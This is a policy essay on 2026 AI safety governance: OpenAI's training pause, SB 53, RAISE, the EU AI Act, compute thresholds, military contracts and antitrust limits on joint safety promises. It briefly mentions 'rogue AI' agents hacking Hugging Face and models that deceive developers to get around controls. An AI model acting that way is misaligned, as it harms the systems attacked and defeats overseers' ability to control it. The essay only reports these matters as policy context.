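OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) appeared to slow the company down in August 2026. The framework tracks dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. If a model reaches the highest level, "Critical", OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, not just before release.

On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (the stage of training that teaches a model to carry out tasks) for the company's latest models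 intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that its new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

OpenAI lost two weeks of training, but the framework may not have been the main reason for the pause. The company also cited the July attack on Hugging Face, and it used the time to secure its research environments. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also links the pause to the hack. OpenAI might well have stopped training without any framework. The framework's influence is easier to see in OpenAI's treatment of Astra, to which it applied the strictest security rules because of a possible Critical rating.

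Anthropic's behaviour also suggests that events mattered more than the wording of its commitments. In February it dropped its firmer promise to pause, and in mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards it had set out. By early September it too had paused some training, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

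OpenAI's pause may not have been voluntary either. SB 53 was already in force, so if Astra was large enough for the law to cover it, ignoring the framework could have been illegal. OpenAI can still change the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that it was already doing so. OpenAI says the new approach will build on the old one and go further, which is plausible after an incident that exposed gaps. Outsiders will have to compare the two versions to judge that claim.

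### How a law makes a framework binding

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework describing their approach to ten topics, including danger thresholds, outside testing and internal use of their models, and then to comply with it. The law does not specify how safe a model must be. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this arrangement as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to check their claims.

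New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties directly on developers of powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties? | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and revenue above $500 million | Developers that meet the same two tests | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or of smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates |
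| What must they publish and follow? | A framework for catastrophic risks; a report with each new covered model | A similar framework | The Act requires testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity; the Code adds a framework, public at least in summary |
| How can they revise the framework? | Freely, but with yearly reviews; they must publish material changes and reasons within 30 days | Freely, but with regular reviews | With regular reviews and a log of changes and reasons, which goes to the AI Office |
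| What is the maximum penalty? | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who enforces it? | The attorney general | The attorney general | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
| When did it take effect? | January 2026 | It takes effect in January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 |

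Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing every new model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. If the developer skips the test, California can seek a penalty. If the developer wrote only that it "may" run such a test, the state has little to enforce. The EU can go further, because a signatory with a weak framework may still fail the Act's own duty to assess and reduce serious risks. The Act also binds Meta, which refused to sign the Code.

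SB 53 also lets a developer change its safety framework without advance notice. The developer has 30 days after a material change to publish the new text and its reasons, so it could weaken a safeguard, release a model the next day and explain the change weeks later. The attorney general could argue that the old version binds the company until it publishes the new one, but the statute does not settle the point.

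For a large company, the EU's maximum fine is far higher than California's. California's maximum for a single violation is $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.002% for one with $50 billion. The EU could fine the larger company up to $1.5 billion. California can add penalties together for several violations, but it would need 1,500 violations at the maximum penalty to reach that figure.

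CSIS reports that drafts of SB 53 and RAISE required independent evaluations, but that the final texts require developers only to disclose whether they used any. Illinois's SB 315, which became law in mid-2026, requires independent evaluations. The EU Code also requires them, unless a signatory's model is similar to one already considered safe or the signatory can't find a qualified evaluator.

The few public signs of enforcement are little evidence of how well these laws work. The Midas Project has alleged that OpenAI violated SB 53 with its coding model, but OpenAI disputes this. California's suit over the Hugging Face attack relies on other laws. Staff who see a breach can't sue over it themselves. Individuals can sue only over retaliation and illegal restrictions on whistleblowing, according to the law firm Steptoe's guide, *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the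 First AI Safety Act*.

According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, the law exempts incident reports and companies' assessments of internal risks from California's public records law. From January 2027, state officials must publish yearly summaries without naming companies. An employee who reports that the company broke its framework may therefore never learn from public records whether the state investigated.

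### Federal attempts to override the states

The Trump administration has tried to displace these state laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December an executive order set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states that pass burdensome ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state laws.

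An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The administration has to persuade a court that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal statute, or persuade Congress to override it. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, still treated a successful challenge as a possibility. It also raised the possibility that the state laws could become a national standard in practice. One reason to expect this is that, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, many developers will probably follow the strictest common rules everywhere.

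The administration has become more worried about powerful models. After Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, officials considered requiring a government review of such models before release. According to CSIS, the order they issued in June created only a voluntary scheme. If Congress replaced the state laws with a similar scheme, developers' frameworks would again be promises that no official could enforce.

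### Do these laws cover a military deal?

SB 53 would rarely apply to a Pentagon deal that staff consider a breach of AI principles, because the law concerns catastrophic risks and excludes lawful federal activity. For example, the Pentagon could lawfully use a model to analyse data on millions of Americans without causing deaths or property damage. That use would not meet the law's threshold even without the exclusion.

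A federal agency may be able to release a developer from a state duty through the terms of its contract. California's SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract" between a developer and a federal agency. Google's classified agreement reportedly obliges it to adjust safety filters when the government asks. If Google's framework promised to keep a particular filter and the Pentagon asked for its removal, Google could say that its contract required the change. California might then be unable to penalise Google for breaking its framework.

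Some duties under SB 53 could still apply. Giving a model to any outside customer counts as deploying it, and a developer must publish a report when it deploys a new covered model or a substantially modified version. A version with fewer safeguards for classified use might qualify, although the developer could redact details for national security reasons. The report must include "generally applicable" restrictions on use, so the public would see a general ban on weapons, but probably not an exception for one customer.

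The EU's law covers more kinds of harm. Under its Code, developers should consider risks to fundamental rights, and the Act itself prohibits certain practices, including some forms of biometric surveillance. A European police force that bought a surveillance system could therefore face a legal limit that, unlike a company's own principles, the developer cannot withdraw. But the Act excludes military uses, so Google's staff could not use it to get a ruling on the Pentagon deal.

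California could not easily close this gap, because the US Constitution limits a state's power to control how the federal government carries out its work. A binding rule on what the Pentagon may do with AI would have to come mainly from Congress.

### Models below the threshold

These laws may also miss many of the most capable models. Both California and New York set their threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or individual arithmetic steps, used in training. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models had exceeded this threshold as of May 2026, two from xAI and one from OpenAI. About fifteen more fell between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶.

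In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that had advanced the state of the art. The disclosure accompanied *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes later stages of training as well as the first. A commenter there pointed out that because Anthropic said only "most", its largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more.

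Anthropic has duties under SB 53 only if it has trained, or started training, at least one model above the law's threshold. If it has, it needs a framework, but the framework has to cover only models above the threshold. A Claude model below the threshold would not need a public safety report, even if it were better at cyberattacks than a rival's larger model. If Anthropic voluntarily includes its smaller models in the framework, the attorney general could argue that the company must comply with the whole document. Anthropic could reply that the law makes only the required part binding.

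A developer can also cross the threshold gradually, because SB 53 counts the original training run together with any later training of the same model. A model that used 6 × 10²⁵ operations at first, and 2.5 × 10²⁵ in each of two later rounds, would total 1.1 × 10²⁶ and become a covered model. If a small model is trained on a larger model's answers, the law doesn't specify whether the larger model's training counts toward the small model's total.

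During the debate over SB 1047, a stricter California bill, critics had already warned that a fixed threshold could miss smaller models trained more efficiently (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, partly because he thought smaller models might prove just as dangerous.

The Hugging Face attack supported the warning somewhat. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that SB 53, the narrower law Newsom later signed, did not cover the attack, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers this a mistake. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish held a similar view and blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold. But a lower threshold might not have been enough, because SB 53 mostly requires developers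 to report incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic damage. Developers must also report models that deceive them to get around their controls, but only when there is evidence of a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish said the threshold might affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently. A company's support for a rule is more credible when the rule would burden that company, though the statement also advertises Anthropic's efficiency.

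If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would keep models of that ability covered for only about two more years. The EU's solution is more durable because its AI Office can designate a smaller model that poses serious risks. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the state's definitions by 1 January 2027, but only the Legislature can adopt them.

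Regulators could also measure ability more directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but warns that basing limits on loss has drawbacks. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, so it can miss dangerous skills that a model acquires later. Limits based on compute or loss also depend on figures that developers usually keep secret. Anthropic says outsiders had generally overestimated its training compute, so an outsider could easily have assumed that the law covered a Claude model when it did not.

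### Will companies promise less?

Like the threat of a lawsuit, a penalty for breaking a safety framework gives companies a reason to write a vaguer one, and SB 53 allows this. It is too early to tell how strong this effect is. About eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, but it gave other reasons. OpenAI is rewriting its framework after a serious incident, which would be a reason to revise it under any law. California's maximum penalties are also small for the largest developers, so fear of bad publicity probably influences their drafting more.

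Legislators can reduce the incentive to write a vague framework by setting a minimum. Under the EU's approach, a company gains less from vagueness because its statutory duties remain. Illinois's independent evaluations may also help, since an evaluator can report that a framework is too vague to test. But detailed requirements can become outdated, and a regulator that knows less than the developers may write bad ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for letting companies choose their testing methods, but a less persuasive one for letting them decide how much risk the public should bear.

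SB 53 makes frameworks harder to ignore but also vaguer. The benefit probably outweighs the harm, because most frameworks were already vague before it passed. The same might not be true of AI principles, which SB 53 does not require anyone to publish.

### Joint promises and antitrust law

Competition is one of the main reasons companies give for weakening their promises, but rivals who try to solve that problem by agreement may face legal challenges. In September 2026 a lawsuit accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that this could harm paying subscribers, presumably by giving them worse products for their money.

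US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, but they must show an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to sustain such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed pauses within about two weeks, but two companies can react to the same danger independently.

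If the companies did agree, safety might not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. An agreement to delay powerful models because rivalry makes developers careless would rest on similar reasoning. Shared testing standards usually carry less legal risk, provided that each company decides for itself when to release a model. Pachocki's proposal would also carry less risk because each developer would adopt the limits individually.

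If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in early 2026 not to sell the Pentagon a model without a binding ban on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon could not have replaced Anthropic with either of the others, and the staff who wrote open letters would have had much of what they wanted. But the government could have called the agreement an illegal boycott. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C. who had together refused to take publicly funded criminal cases until the city raised their fees, even though they argued that higher fees would benefit their clients.

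The AI companies would have a better defence than those lawyers, because they would be giving up revenue rather than demanding more. American courts have also protected some purely political boycotts. Still, few executives would want to test that defence against the government that had just punished Anthropic for refusing alone. Each company can lawfully adopt the same red line on its own, but without an agreement none can count on the others to keep it. Congress could remove the problem by exempting narrow safety agreements from antitrust law, or by imposing the same limit on every supplier.
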